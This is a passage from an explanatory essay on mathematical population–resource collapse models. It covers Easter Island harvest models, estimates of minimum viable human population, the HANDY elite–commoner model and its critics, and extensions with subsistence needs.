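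The peak does not match either. With 50 settlers in the year 400, a numerical solution of the equations peaks at about 4,700 people around 950, whereas the published peak is at about 1300, according to the news article. A smaller founding group would delay the peak without making it much higher. The paper describes its curves as "inspired by" the equations, so the authors may have used other values for the plot. The final population is not a successful prediction, because the authors had already used it to estimate *a*.

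Bologna and Flores say that the exact value of the regrowth rate g hardly affects the population's history, since g is so much smaller than r. This is true while the population rises and peaks, when harvesting far exceeds regrowth. But N* is close to g/a in their run, so doubling g nearly doubles the final population, and g largely determines whether their extinction condition holds.

It also determines how long extinction would take. The published paper describes the approach to equilibrium as an oscillation, but with g a tenth of r the roots of the quadratic are real, so the population falls towards 490 without rebounding. Near the end, the gap between the population and 490 takes about six centuries to halve. If M were 500, the population would be small and shrink very slowly for many generations before it crossed the threshold.

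Some economists did at least want a model that produces a long decline without a rebound. In *Agroecology of an Island Economy*, Wolcott and Conrad objected that models which spiral towards a steady state do not suit islands where the population peaks and then declines permanently.

### A second source of food

All these calculations assume that people have nothing to live on once the palms are gone. Bologna and Flores considered adding a constant to the carrying capacity to account for fish, but left it out because the islanders could not make full use of fishing without boats. In the 2008 simulation they instead tripled the island's area to represent fishing grounds and substitutes for palm wood, though the fish in effect still disappear along with the trees. Tripling the area does not change the population curve, because they also fixed the number of people that the enlarged area could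 support at 20,000.

A separate food supply changes the result much more. Suppose fish and crops could support F people without any forest, so that the carrying capacity is cR + F. *Global dynamics and integrability of a Leslie-Gower predator-prey model* (2024) analyses equations of this form for a predator with a second food source. In the present notation, it shows that the forest disappears and the people survive whenever aF > g. The F people who live on other food keep cutting trees faster than the last few can regrow.

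This has the same form as the rough extinction condition, with F in place of M. If aM > g and the other food can support at least M people, then aF > g too, and the forest dies out while the population settles at F. An alternative food supply large enough for a viable population therefore reverses the outcome. With a at 2 millionths and g at 0.004, that supply would have to feed more than 2,000 people for the forest to disappear. An island that has lost all its palms but still has people is easier to explain this way than with the original equations, in which neither palms nor people can vanish.

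### A harvest that does not fall with the stock

Before Bologna and Flores, the mathematicians Basener and Ross (2005), in *Booming and Crashing Populations and Easter Island*, had proposed a model in which the population can reach zero within a finite time. Measuring the resource so that one unit supports one person, their equations are

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/R)

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − hN.

The first equation is Bologna and Flores's with c equal to 1. The second differs from theirs only in the harvest term, in which each person removes a fixed h units a year instead of a fixed fraction of what remains. Merico calls the two models very similar, which is fair for the boom, but whether the equations allow extinction depends on this term.

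In the Bologna–Flores model, harvesters take a fraction of the stock, so their catch shrinks with the resource and the last trees are almost safe. In Basener and Ross's model, each person takes a fixed amount, so the harvest doesn't slow as the resource runs out. Bologna and Flores point out this difference. A resource at zero stays at zero in their model, whereas Basener and Ross's equation would push it below zero if anyone were still alive to harvest.

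The number of people per unit of stock, s = N/R, shows when this leads to extinction. Once the stock is nearly gone, the equations give approximately

ds/dt = (r − g)s + (h − r)s².

If h is greater than r, the squared term is positive and s becomes infinite in a finite time, so the stock and the population both reach zero. If the resource regrows more slowly than the population can grow, a harvest between g and r sends both towards zero, but they never reach it. The population and resource can coexist only if h is less than g, and then they settle at K(1 − h/g).

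Nucci and Sanchini (2015), in *Symmetries, Lagrangians and Conservation Laws of an Easter Island Population Model*, found an exact formula for one case between those limits. The population starts at 1,000 with 20,000 units of resource, and r is 2 percent, g is 1 percent and h is 0.015. According to their formula, the population peaks at about 10,100 after 180 years and then collapses, falling to 3,200 by year 300 and losing more than four-fifths of that over the next century, to reach 500 by year 400.

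The next table keeps their starting point and growth rates but varies the harvest. In Bologna and Flores's model, the parameter a is set so that each person takes the same amount from an untouched stock as in Basener and Ross's model.

| Harvest per person from an untouched stock, units a year | Fixed amount (Basener and Ross) | Fixed fraction (Bologna and Flores) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | Settles at 5,000 people | Settles at 11,400 people |
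| 0.015 | Fades away, with less than one person after about 710 years | Settles at 8,000 people |
| 0.03 | Extinct after about 210 years | Settles at 5,000 people |

The columns differ only because of the harvest assumption. Güngör and Torres (2018), in *Integrability of the Basener-Ross model with time-dependent coefficients*, say that researchers regard the model as plausible for ancient civilisations because of its variety of outcomes, including extinction in finite time. *Darboux integrability and dynamics of the Basener-Ross population model* (2020) reports fifteen qualitatively different patterns of behaviour. But a model with a wider range of outcomes is easier to fit to a historical record even if its assumptions are no more realistic.

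People who need a certain amount of firewood or food may work longer hours to get it as trees become scarce, so a fixed harvest is believable for part of the decline. It is much less believable when only a few trees are left, because finding them takes time and the islanders might switch to something else. The outcome also depends on the population equation, which lets the death rate rise without limit as the stock runs out, so nobody outlives the last tree. Under Brander and Taylor's rule for births and deaths, the population cannot shrink by more than about 10 percent a decade. With that rule and a fixed harvest, the forest could still vanish in a finite time, but the people would outlive it and dwindle over centuries.

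## How small a human population can become and still recover

Bologna and Flores's extinction condition depends on M, the minimum viable population, which can't be calculated from their equations. Published estimates for humans range from about a hundred to tens of thousands. Much of that variation comes from different standards for how likely survival must be and over what period.

### Why small populations die out

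Luck in births and deaths averages out among thousands of people but not among dozens. Suppose the women of an isolated group bear daughters at a yearly rate b and die at a yearly rate d. In the simplest random model, a group starting with n women has a (d/b)ⁿ chance of eventually dying out. With b at 3.5 percent and d at 3 percent, a group starting with ten women has a 21 percent chance of dying out, and one starting with fifty has less than one chance in 2,000. The risk is much higher without growth. If b and d are both 3 percent, fifty women have a 19 percent chance of having no living descendants in the female line after a thousand years.

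Small groups also run short of partners, partly because chance can leave them with too many of one sex. In ten births, eight or more children will be of the same sex about 11 percent of the time, but an imbalance that large almost never occurs in a hundred births. Rules against marrying relatives limit the choice further, and where relatives do marry, inbreeding makes harmful inherited conditions more common.

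Storms, epidemics and raids kill a similar share of a population whether it is large or small. A shock that kills 95 percent leaves 500 survivors out of 10,000, but only five out of 100. Each kind of loss makes the others more dangerous, and conservation biologists call this feedback an extinction vortex.

In *Modelling population persistence on islands*, Duncan and Forsyth analysed 164 introductions of six mammal species to 85 New Zealand islands. The risk of extinction was highest just after the animals arrived and fell to a low level within about 25 years.

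### The Allee effect

In the logistic equation, a small population grows at its fastest rate. The Allee effect is the opposite tendency: individuals in a small group survive or reproduce less well because there are too few others around. In its strong form, growth turns negative below some threshold A. One equation with this property is

dN/dt = r(N − A)(1 − N/C).

If the growth rate r is 2 percent, the carrying capacity C is 2,000 and the threshold A is 50, a group of 60 people grows, slowly at first, while a group of 40 shrinks and dies out in about 80 years.

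Unlike the minimum viable population M, the Allee threshold A is part of the equation. It marks the population size at which expected growth changes sign, whereas M is the size needed for a given probability of survival over a given period. A population just above A may fall below it by chance, so M has to be larger than A if survival is to be likely. In a model with a strong Allee effect, a temporary crash below A leads to extinction even if the resource would later have recovered.

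### Genetic rules of thumb

The best-known thresholds come from genetics and refer to effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. In a closed population, the inbreeding coefficient F after t generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ.

In 1980 Franklin and Soulé proposed that an effective population size (Ne) of 50 is enough to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, meaning about five generations. After five generations at that size, the inbreeding coefficient (F) reaches about 5 percent, slightly less than in the children of first cousins. Franklin also proposed an Ne of 500 to preserve a population's ability to evolve indefinitely. At that size, chance removes a thousandth of the genetic variation in each generation, roughly the amount Franklin expected mutation to restore.

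Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, argued for at least doubling both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. They calculate that five generations at an Ne of 50 would reduce a typical wild population's fitness, its combined ability to survive and reproduce, by 26 percent. Limiting the loss to 10 percent, the most they would accept, would require an Ne of 142 by their calculation, but they settled on 100 because the data are limited and natural selection may remove some harmful genes. Without that selection, five generations at an Ne of 100 would reduce fitness by about 14 percent.

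They argue against 500 because Franklin's balance applies to traits with little effect on survival. Fitness depends more on mildly harmful mutations, some of which become useful when conditions change. These mutations are rare, so chance easily removes them. Fruit flies that researchers kept at an Ne of 500 for more than fifty generations had noticeably fewer rare visible mutations than wild flies. Jamieson and Allendorf had defended the older numbers in 2012, partly because they doubted that a loss of evolutionary potential leads to extinction.

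Frankham and colleagues convert these sizes into head counts using the average for wild species, in which Ne is 10 to 20 percent of the number of adults. An Ne of 100 then means 500 to 1,000 adults, and an Ne of 1,000 means 5,000 to 10,000. Counting children might double the totals. The ratio varies with lifespan and age at maturity, so it could differ for humans.

A population can fall below either threshold without dying out. In their joint paper, Bradshaw, Frankham and Brook accept that a population with an Ne below 1,000 is not doomed in the short to medium term. But Bradshaw (2014), in *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few*, warned conservationists that aiming for fewer than thousands of animals amounts to "managing for extinction".

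### Estimates of survival itself

Other researchers simulate a population many times and count how often it survives. Traill and colleagues pooled estimates from such work across species in 2007. From their data, Frankham and colleagues estimated that a typical species needs at least several thousand individuals for a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, or about 1,100 years for people. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* reports that Reed and colleagues had earlier estimated an average minimum of 7,316 adults, and a median of 5,816, for 102 vertebrate populations. It also cites a review that suggested a minimum in the hundreds.

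Modellers can easily misuse such figures in a collapse model by treating a population slightly below the 99 percent threshold as doomed. The threshold is a safety margin, and such a population still has almost a 99 percent chance of lasting a millennium.

Simulations of human populations don't rely on estimates from other animals. In 1976 McArthur, Saunders and Tweedie simulated births, marriages and deaths in very small isolated groups, with the settlement of Pacific islands in mind. Ruxton and Wilkinson modelled the same problem for early humans in *Population trajectories for accidental versus planned colonisation of islands*. They found that accidental castaways would succeed about half as often as a planned party of the same size, but that occasional small arrivals over the following centuries could make up for this disadvantage.

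*Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues, 2019) simulates the settlement of the Ice Age continent that joined Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea. The model uses the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and includes random catastrophes. The chance of the population falling below 50 people within 100 generations, about 2,800 years, levelled off at around 10 percent once the founding group numbered 1,300 to 1,550. Groups of about 130 arriving every 70 years for seven centuries kept the risk equally low. The results depend heavily on death rates and fertility, but the estimate is cautious because the researchers chose the slowest-growing population of the three they considered.

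Simulations of multi-generation space voyages have produced much lower numbers. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage in a ship with room for 500. All the simulated missions succeeded with 98 founders, about half succeeded with 50, and none succeeded with fewer than 28. In the simulations, crew members lived to about 80 on average, had more children whenever there was room, and could not have children with any relative.

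The ban on inbreeding caused many of the failures. With 60 founders and a ban, three of ten sample voyages failed within the first thousand years because the crew could not find enough permitted partners. When moderate inbreeding was allowed, crews of 60 arrived without trouble. A disaster that killed 30 percent of the crew in year 2500 never ended a mission, since the surviving crews had grown to several hundred by then. All 100 runs with 98 founders succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation and other genetic processes.

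They also tested two earlier proposals. The anthropologist John Moore had recommended 150 to 180 people, and Cameron Smith 14,000 to 44,000 for a voyage of five generations. Under a fixed rule of about two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out after some 600 years and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300. Both died out because two children per woman were too few to make up for infertility and early deaths.

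| Estimate | Size | Standard | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original short-term rule | Ne of 50, or 250–500 adults | Avoids serious inbreeding | 5 generations |
| Frankham and colleagues, short term | Ne of 100, or 500–1,000 adults | Loses about 10% of fitness | 5 generations |
| Frankham and colleagues, long term | Ne of 1,000, or 5,000–10,000 adults | Keeps the ability to evolve | Indefinite |
| Traill and colleagues' data | Several thousand | 99% survival | 40 generations |
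| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300–1,550 founders | About 90% chance of staying above 50 people | 100 generations |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 founders | Every simulated voyage succeeds | 6,300 years |

### Islands that recovered and islands found empty

Easter Island's population fell from about 3,000 in 1862 to 111 in 1877, a loss of 96 percent in fifteen years. Slave traders from Peru took about a third of the islanders, and the few who returned brought smallpox. Brander and Taylor put the population at about 2,100 by the early 1990s, which implies average growth of 2.6 percent a year from births and immigration together.

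The islanders had already survived for some six centuries with a low effective population size. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) reports the genomes of 15 people who were probably born before the raids. On average, the stretches of DNA that were identical on both copies of a chromosome totalled about eight times the length found in Eurasian genomes. Most were short, a sign of distant shared ancestry in a small population, and the parents of these 15 people were not close relatives. The recovery after 1877 shows that about a hundred people can be enough for a population to recover when food is available and newcomers arrive.

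Elsewhere in Polynesia, settlers left or died out. Leppard (2016), in *Between Deterministic and Random Process in Prehistoric Pacific Island Abandonment*, lists thirteen such islands, including Pitcairn, Henderson, Norfolk and Nihoa. The latest dated archaeological traces of people are from between about 1500 and 1560 on Henderson, Norfolk and Raoul, and possibly from the 1630s on Nihoa, but the islands may have emptied later.

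Leppard suggests that settlers multiplied, used up easy prey such as seabirds, and then declined after their contact with other islands had weakened. Disease or a change in climate could then have wiped out the remaining people. The archaeologist Atholl Anderson gives more weight to the food supply, because these islands were too small, too dry or too poor in reef life for people to replace the lost game with farming and fishing. Neither account easily explains why people survived on Easter Island and the Chathams, which were also fragile. Leppard allows that chance may have determined which islands lost their people.

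A group may abandon an island that could have supported it biologically, so an empty island does not prove that anyone died there. As the sea rose after the last Ice Age, it cut off land between Australia and Tasmania that could have fed 300 to 500 people. Jones (1978), in *Calories and Bytes*, found no sign that a group had stayed behind, and concluded that people had moved away before the crossing became too dangerous. Tasmanian tribes typically numbered about 450, and Jones thought they were unwilling to split up.

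Tasmania is the strongest evidence for long survival at a modest size. Its people were cut off from the mainland for some 12,000 years before British settlement, and Jones estimated their population at about 4,000. If half were adults and the usual ratio of effective to adult population applies, the effective population size (Ne) was 200 to 400, below even Franklin's long-term threshold. Jones's figure is uncertain, and colonial writers' guesses ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000.

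### Keeping skills alive

The Tasmanians survived, but Jones believed that they lost technologies in their isolation, including boomerangs, barbed spears and stone tools with handles. One explanation he considered was that the number of ideas in a society is proportional to the number of people interacting.

Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a model in 2004, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, N learners copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, and the best of them may surpass it. The average change in the top skill per generation is

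−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

Skill therefore declines if N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold is about 600 people when α/β is 7, about 1,700 when it is 8, and about 4,600 when it is 9. A slightly harder craft needs a much larger population, while simple crafts can survive in a small one. Estimating a single threshold for a whole society would require measuring α and β for each skill.

Critics dispute both the history and the mechanism. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, so a simple toolkit need not result from failed learning. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues objected in 2016 that learners rarely have access to the best practitioner in a whole population, and that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak. Jones himself noticed that Tasmania supported roughly as many people as the mainland did in similar environments, despite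 its simpler tools.

A small population may be unable to sustain specialised work. If a society can support one metalworker for every 500 people, and needs four for the craft to survive accidents and early deaths, it needs 2,000 people for metalworking alone. A society that fell below that number would lose complexity, though its population might still grow.

### Values of M for collapse models

For a population that has crashed but has food and room to grow, an M of 50 to 150 is reasonable. In that range, extinction within a few generations is a real possibility but far from certain. An isolated population that stays small for a thousand years or more needs a higher value, and 500 to 1,500 fits the human simulations and the short-term genetic rules. Values of several thousand make sense only if the modeller wants survival to be almost certain or wants to preserve the population's ability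 to evolve.

With Bologna and Flores's harvest rates, Easter Island meets their extinction condition only if M exceeds a threshold of 1,100 to 2,700. The lower part of that range is defensible as a cautious minimum for surviving millennia. But it is too high to be the size below which the islanders were bound to die out, because it is at least ten times the number alive in 1877, from which the population recovered.

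## Inequality and stored wealth: the HANDY model

The models so far assume that people have no savings and that everyone in a given society eats the same amount. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014) dropped both assumptions in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*. Animals begin to die soon after they outgrow their food supply, but people can live for a time on the surplus of earlier years, so the HANDY model adds a store of wealth. It also splits the population into elites and commoners, because in many complex societies a small elite has controlled that surplus.

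### The four equations

Let N now be the number of commoners, E the number of elites, R the stock of nature and W the stored wealth. With the paper's standard birth and death rates, the equations are:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − aNR

dW/dt = aNR − ps(N + κE)

dN/dt = (0.06p − 0.04)N

dE/dt = (0.06 min(1, κp) − 0.04)E

Nature regrows logistically, and only commoners harvest it. Everything they harvest goes into the store, from which each commoner is due a subsistence salary s and each elite κ times as much. People receive a fraction p of their full salary. This fraction is 1 while the store holds at least ten years of full salaries for everyone, and below that level it falls in proportion to the store.

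The birth rate is 3 percent a year, and the death rate rises from 1 percent among the well fed to 7 percent among the starving. A well-fed group therefore grows by 2 percent a year, and a group with nothing to eat shrinks by 4 percent. In a shortage, consumption falls by the same proportion for elites and commoners, but elites start from a higher level. If elites normally consume 100 times as much per person (κ = 100), their death rate stays normal until p, the fraction of normal consumption that each group still receives, falls below 1 percent. By then, commoners are dying at almost the maximum rate.

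The paper sets K at 100 units, s at 0.0005 units a year and g at 1, so a depleted stock regrows at 100 percent a year, 250 times the rate Brander and Taylor chose for Easter Island.

### Carrying capacity and the best harvest rate

In a society without elites, births match deaths when p is two-thirds. Each person must then harvest 2s/3 a year, which gives

R* = 2s/(3a) and N* = (g/a)(1 − R*/K).

This equilibrium has the same form as Brander and Taylor's. Motesharrei and colleagues call N* the carrying capacity, although it is a long-run level that depends on the harvest rate, not on the current amount of nature. N* is again highest when R* is half of K, which happens at a harvest rate of 4s/(3K), or 6.67 millionths a year. This rate supports 75,000 people, who receive a third less than the subsistence salary and die at three times the normal rate.

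In the paper, each run starts with 100 people and no stored wealth, and each has a higher harvest rate than the last. The populations below follow from the formula for N*.

| Harvest rate, as a multiple of the best rate | Equilibrium population (N*) | Outcome of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | Smooth approach to equilibrium |
| 2.5 | 48,000 | Overshoot, then shrinking oscillations |
| 4 | 32,800 | Repeated crashes that almost wipe out the population |
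| 5.5 | 24,800 | Nature, wealth and population all fall to zero |

### How the store delays famine

At 2.5 times the best harvest rate, production falls behind consumption when the population reaches about 48,000. By then the store holds about 55 years of full rations, according to an approximate solution of the equations. People keep eating normally, and the population grows by 2 percent a year for more than three decades while nature shrinks to almost nothing. The population peaks at about 94,000, nearly twice what the society can support, and then starves.

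In the Brander–Taylor model, a regrowth rate of 3.5 percent a year was enough to remove nearly all the overshoot. In HANDY, nature regrows almost thirty times faster. If people ate each year's harvest and saved nothing, the population would level off near 48,000 with hardly any overshoot. Stored wealth is therefore a separate source of delay, and it can cause overshoot even when the resource regrows quickly.

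The length of the delay is less believable, because at 5.5 times the optimal depletion rate the store grows to about 150 years of full consumption, and nothing in it spoils. *Population Collapse in Elite-Dominated Societies* (Akhavan and Yorke, 2019) adds a decay rate for stored food, which shortens the delay.

### Whether nature can reach zero

Motesharrei and colleagues present irreversible collapse as an important feature of their model and attribute it to the accumulation of wealth. But the harvest is proportional to the remaining stock, as in Bologna and Flores's model, so it can never reduce the stock to zero. Shillor and Ali Kadhim (2023) prove this in *Analysis and Simulations of the HANDY Model with Social Mobility* for an extended version with the same equation for renewable resources.

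The resource stock reaches zero because of the method of calculation. The 2014 simulations advance in one-year steps, with limited numerical precision. In *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024), a team that includes all three original authors, report that such steps can push the stock below zero, after which the equation drives it towards minus infinity. They therefore reset a negative stock to zero, from which it cannot regrow. They also count a population of two or fewer as extinct.

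In continuous time, at 5.5 times the best rate, the stock falls below 10⁻⁴⁰ units and then recovers, and the population falls to roughly a hundred people before it starts growing again. A stock that small is far less than one living tree or animal, so treating it as zero is reasonable. But doing so adds a minimum viable stock that is not in the equations, much as Bologna and Flores added a minimum viable population.

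### Non-workers and elites

In the paper's "equitable" society, non-workers, such as children in school or retired people, eat as much as workers. With 25 non-workers for every 100 workers, the best harvest rate per worker rises by a quarter, and the largest sustainable population is still 75,000. Higher harvest rates again produce oscillations, then cycles, then extinction. Raising the number of non-workers from 25 to 600 in the run that ended in extinction prevents the collapse, because the average harvest per member of society falls by more than 80 percent, to just below the best rate. Motesharrei and colleagues note that a shorter working week would have the same effect.

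An unequal society can die out even when it harvests at the best rate. In the paper's main example, each elite claims 100 times as much as a commoner (κ = 100). The elite population starts at 0.001 and grows 2 percent a year, so it takes about 345 years to reach one person, and for the first five centuries the society looks the same as the egalitarian one. By about year 675 there are some 750 elites, who together claim as much as 75,000 commoners would. The stored wealth runs out, the commoners starve, and the elites die out after them, while nature regrows to its maximum.

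The paper calls this a Type-L collapse, for the disappearance of labour, and one that begins with the exhaustion of nature a Type-N collapse. Both can end in extinction. Inequality and heavy depletion can also act together. With κ at 100 and the harvest rate at 15 times the optimal rate, the society collapses within about 250 years after the commoners exceed their carrying capacity.

### Why the commoners starve while nature recovers

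In the Type-L run, a commoner working in fully regrown nature would harvest 0.00067 units a year, twice what is needed to keep the population steady, so the few remaining workers could easily feed themselves. But in the model, their whole harvest goes into the store, where the elites' claims reduce everyone's consumption to almost nothing. If commoners could keep slightly more than half of what they harvested, they would not die out.

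This outcome also depends on the assumed rule for births and deaths. Elites have the same birth rate as commoners and always eat more, so they never shrink faster. When the commoners' numbers are steady, p is two-thirds, and any elite with κ of 1.5 or more still grows by the full 2 percent a year. Famine does not correct the imbalance, because once both groups are starving they shrink at the same 4 percent a year. Elites in the model never take up work, limit their families or lower their pay.

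Motesharrei and colleagues also show two unequal societies that survive, with κ reduced to 10. For both groups to hold steady, the birth rates must satisfy an exact equality:

7% − elite birth rate = κ × (7% − commoner birth rate).

The model runs meet the condition for an unequal equilibrium with a birth rate of 2 percent for elites and 6.5 percent for commoners, which is more than double the commoners' standard rate. At equilibrium, commoners receive a twelfth of the subsistence salary and 6.5 percent of them die each year, which implies an average life of about 15 years. "Human and Nature Dynamics (HANDY)" concludes from these runs that societies must greatly reduce inequality and keep population growth below critical levels. The runs show that an unequal equilibrium is mathematically possible, but they are poor support for this policy advice.

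### When an elite makes extinction certain

Akhavan and Yorke asked how much of this depends on the exact equations. They call a society elite-dominated if elites always eat more than commoners and more food never lowers a group's growth rate. They proved that every such society in the HANDY model dies out, however few elites it starts with. This holds even if the regrowth rate, harvest rate and κ vary over time, provided κ stays above 1 by some fixed margin.

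The proof relies on the ratio of commoners to elites, which can never rise because elites grow at least as fast as commoners. Whenever the number of commoners is nearly constant, the elites are still growing, so the ratio falls by at least a fixed fraction. If this kept happening, the ratio would fall towards zero, and since limited resources also limit the number of elites, the commoners would die out. If it stopped happening, the number of commoners would have to either grow without limit, which is impossible, or shrink to zero. Once the commoners are gone, the elites die out too because nobody feeds them.

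The theorem gives no date. If elites ate only 1 percent more than commoners, their population would grow by 0.04 percent a year while the commoner population held steady, and the ratio of elites to commoners would take about 1,700 years to double. Over such a long period, the assumption that rules of inheritance and pay stay fixed is much less plausible than the mathematics.

Akhavan and Yorke point out that real populations do not all collapse, and suggest downward mobility as a reason. In many societies the eldest son inherited the family's wealth, which limited the size of the elite. Their model adds a flow of μE² people a year from elites to commoners, so each elite member's chance of becoming a commoner rises with the size of the elite. For some parameter values the two groups then settle at a stable equilibrium. Shillor and Ali Kadhim allow movement in both directions and also find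 stable societies. But as they raise κ from 1 to 5 and then 10, the swings before equilibrium grow larger, and in some of them the population almost dies out.

*Sustainability or societal collapse* (Tonnelier, 2023) maps how the long-run outcome changes with the depletion rate and inequality. For some values, the same society can either reach a sustainable equilibrium or cycle endlessly between prosperity and collapse, depending on its starting point. A large enough disaster could therefore push a stable society into these cycles even if its depletion rate and inequality stayed the same.

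Patry and colleagues tested shocks in the egalitarian model. Each year they changed the population by a random percentage, typically about 3 percent in one set of runs and 10 percent in another, and they repeated each case 1,000 times. The 3 percent shocks made little difference at the best harvest rate or at 2.5 times that rate. At 5.5 times the best rate, they saved some societies that would otherwise have collapsed. At four times the best rate, the cycles seemed to fade, but the published curves are averages, and cycles that drift out of step would cancel in an average even if each society kept crashing. With 10 percent shocks, the cycles disappeared from the averages altogether. Patry and colleagues conclude that HANDY's results are robust to shocks of up to about 10 percent, a conclusion that fits the results at lower harvest rates better than those at higher ones.

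### Resources that never regrow

The 2014 HANDY model combines forests, sunlight and fossil fuels in one stock that regrows. In *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model* (2019), Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma removed the elites to produce a simpler model that falls between Brander and Taylor's model and HANDY. Badoual and colleagues extended it in 2026 by adding a separate stock that only shrinks.

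Their harvest rule also has a ceiling. One person can extract at most h units of renewable resources in a given time, however plentiful they are. Suppose each person consumes B units in that time. A steady population eventually uses up the non-renewable stock, so it must live on renewables alone, which is impossible if B exceeds h. If h is too high, however, people strip the renewable stock faster than it can regrow. With C as the maximum renewable stock, in scaled units, a steady state requires

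B < h < B + C.

This condition is necessary for survival but does not guarantee it. In a run with B at 1.5 and h at 1, the society dies out. Tripling the initial non-renewable stock raises the peak population and delays the collapse, and a much larger stock can make the society look stable for a long time. When B is 0.6, the population settles at a steady level after the non-renewable stock is gone. In these runs, whether the society collapses depends on whether renewables can meet each person's consumption, and the size of the non-renewable stock affects the timing.

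Badoual and colleagues then tested whether a society could be rescued after its crash had begun. In one case, they cut h from 2.5 to 1.4. Renewables recovered, but people still consumed too much and later died out. Cutting consumption to its minimum at the same moment saved the society, though a slightly later or weaker response would have failed. After a long stable period, the survivors could return to their old rates of extraction and consumption without another collapse, partly because the rescue depends on a large loss of life, which had left a smaller population.

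Environmental damage can remove that chance. In another society, nature's capacity fell as the population grew. People survived if the capacity recovered when the population shrank, even after a delay, but died out if the damage was permanent. The paper's abstract says that permanent damage "inevitably precipitates population collapse", which overstates its results. In a society with a more secure steady state, permanent damage caused extinction only when each person did about three times as much harm.

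Other extensions suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Shillor and Ali Kadhim report that slower use of non-renewables leads to much larger steady populations. Their formulas for the steady state do not contain the rate of non-renewable use, so these larger populations were probably temporary. Badiale and Cravero (2026), in *Socio-Environmental Models with Low-Dimensional Nonlinear ODEs*, include pollution and let human ingenuity replenish non-renewable resources at a limited rate. They prove that wealth cannot grow steadily without limit. Their model allows stable societies with people, wealth and natural resources, but pollution confines them to very particular parameter ranges.

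### The "NASA study" and the main objections

HANDY became famous before it was published. On 14 March 2014 the Guardian ran a story by Nafeez Ahmed under a headline about a "Nasa-funded study" and the "irreversible collapse" of industrial civilisation. Wall reports in *NASA Clarifies Its Role in Civilization-Collapse Study* that people shared the story more than 113,000 times on Facebook within a week. NASA replied that it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the paper and did not endorse it. It said the researchers had used tools developed for a separate NASA activity. Ahmed (2014) maintained in *The "Nasa collapse study" controversy* that NASA money had partly paid for the model's development, but accepted that the wording had misled people. The Guardian amended the story.

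Tainter made the most serious criticism, in comments to Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*. He objected that the HANDY paper never defines collapse, mixes different kinds of events in its examples, and has no evidence that elite consumption caused any ancient society to collapse. The paper classes the Maya collapse as Type-L and Easter Island's as Type-N, but it does not fit a simulation to either society's record. Nine years later, Shillor and Ali Kadhim still described whether the model could fit historical collapses as an open question.

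Motesharrei and colleagues had said in the paper that they wanted a framework for "thought experiments", not a description of actual cases. Deborah Rogers, a Stanford researcher who models inequality, defended them on similar grounds in a statement that Ahmed published, arguing that a model should be simple and that critics should examine its specific mechanisms. This is a good answer to Robert Wilson, a doctoral student in mathematical ecology, who compared modelling humanity with eight equations to "replicating the Sistine Chapel using a crayon". It does not answer Tainter, because elites who never adapt are the mechanism behind the Type-L result. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledged that holding κ constant is a limitation, and planned to let later versions of the model determine it.

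Wilson also objected that modern economies depend on non-renewable resources. Ahmed replied that the paper combines all types of resource in a single stock. But that stock can regrow at up to 100 percent a year, which coal and oil cannot do. The 2014 paper says its unequal runs come closest to today's world, but ten years later Patry and colleagues restricted HANDY to societies between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

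## What prevents or worsens collapse in the models: rules, subsistence needs, thresholds and trade

HANDY adds stored wealth, elites and a new rule for births and deaths at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a crash. Most economists who built on Brander and Taylor's model changed one assumption at a time. In the original, people always give 40 percent of their labour to the harvest, nobody limits how much they take, the forest can recover from any level, tools never improve and the island has no neighbours.

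Whether the equilibrium stays stable under several of these changes comes down to one comparison. Suppose the stock shrinks by 1 percent, which cuts each person's harvest by ε percent and the forest's total regrowth by ρ percent. Let n and q again be the small fractional departures of population and stock from equilibrium, and let v be the fraction of the stock that regrows each decade at equilibrium. Then

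dn/dt = mεq and dq/dt = −vn − v(ε − ρ)q.

A disturbance fades if ε is greater than ρ, meaning that the harvest falls faster than regrowth does, and grows if ε is smaller than ρ. In Brander and Taylor's model, ε is 1 and ρ is always below 1, so the equilibrium is always stable.

### A minimum need for food

Pezzey and Anderies assume that each person first harvests a minimum of s units a decade and then gives 40 percent of any remaining labour to further harvesting. If α is again the productivity of a full-time harvester, the harvest per person is

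0.4αR + 0.6s.

The first part shrinks with the forest, as in Brander and Taylor's model, and the second is fixed, as in Basener and Ross's. Once a full-time harvester can no longer bring in s, people spend all their time harvesting and the formula becomes αR.

With s at 0.015 and the other Easter Island values unchanged, the population peaks at about 16,000 instead of 10,000, then falls much further. Hungry people work harder at harvesting, so the population keeps growing until the stock is down to 4,000 units, rather than 6,250. Below 1,500 units, harvesting takes up everyone's time, and statue carving stops from about 1150 to 1650. This is a loss of social complexity, as far as a model with two occupations can represent one. It happens after the population has begun to fall.

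The subsistence minimum also makes the equilibrium less stable. At 4,000 units, ε is 0.64 and ρ is 0.5, so each swing is about three-quarters the size of the one before, compared with a fifth in the original model. ε and ρ are equal when s reaches 0.0177, and above that value booms and busts repeat indefinitely.

Pezzey and Anderies then adjusted several parameters, including s, to match a population peak of about 10,000, the European population estimates and an end to carving around 1500. Their run fits better than Brander and Taylor's, but Pezzey and Anderies had an extra parameter to adjust and chose the values to produce that fit.

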